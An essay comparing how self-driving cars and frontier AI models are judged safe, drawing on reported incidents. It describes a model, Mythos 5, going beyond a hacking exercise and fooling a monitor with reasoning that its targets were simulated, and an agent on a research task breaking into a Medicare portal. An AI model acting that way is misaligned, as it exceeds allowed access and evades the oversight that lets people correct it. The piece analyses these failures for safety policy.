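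Keeping an AI agent in a sealed environment, or letting it open only listed files and websites, is a precaution much like keeping robotaxis in the depot when snow is forecast. One difference is that a model's reasoning can undermine a precaution, which isn't usually a problem with cars. When Anthropic tested new monitoring software on the recorded incidents, one type of monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the systems under attack were simulated.

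The crisis test for cars relies on a reference driver, and there is no agreed equivalent for a frontier model. Anthropic came close to using one when it wrote that a human participant would probably have realized, from the lengths to which Mythos 5 went, that this was no longer just an exercise. That standard is workable for hacking tests, because professional testers normally have written permission listing the systems they may touch, and a careful tester who strayed outside the list would stop and ask. Other uses have no comparable profession to set a standard. No careful human has ever advised millions of people at the same time, or worked for 34 hours without a break, as one model in these exercises did.

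General-purpose models also have nothing like a car's operational design domain, because people ask them to do almost anything. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had been given an ordinary research task, and to foresee the break-in, a tester would have had to think of Australian government statistics websites. A regulator can require developers to test for known dangers, but it can't list every situation. This weakens the precautions test, but it weakens the crisis test more, because a limit on what an agent can reach also works in situations nobody foresaw.

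The harm record is the least useful of the three measures for frontier models. Nobody publishes a figure for AI agents comparable to Waymo's mileage, and it isn't obvious which humans to compare them with. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate comes from unusual exercises in which the model's task was to attack something.

Counting past harms doesn't help with a catastrophe that may happen only once and cause more damage than any developer could pay for. By the method RAND used for road deaths, three years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above 63%, and ten years would rule out only a chance above 26%. These figures also assume that the models stay the same, but developers replace them every few months.

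Aviation authorities face the same problem with new airliners, but they have learned what to look for from a century of crashes. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misconduct as serious as this summer's. The company had never staged a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of being real or simulated and could not be solved within the rules, and it expects that its tests still have other gaps.
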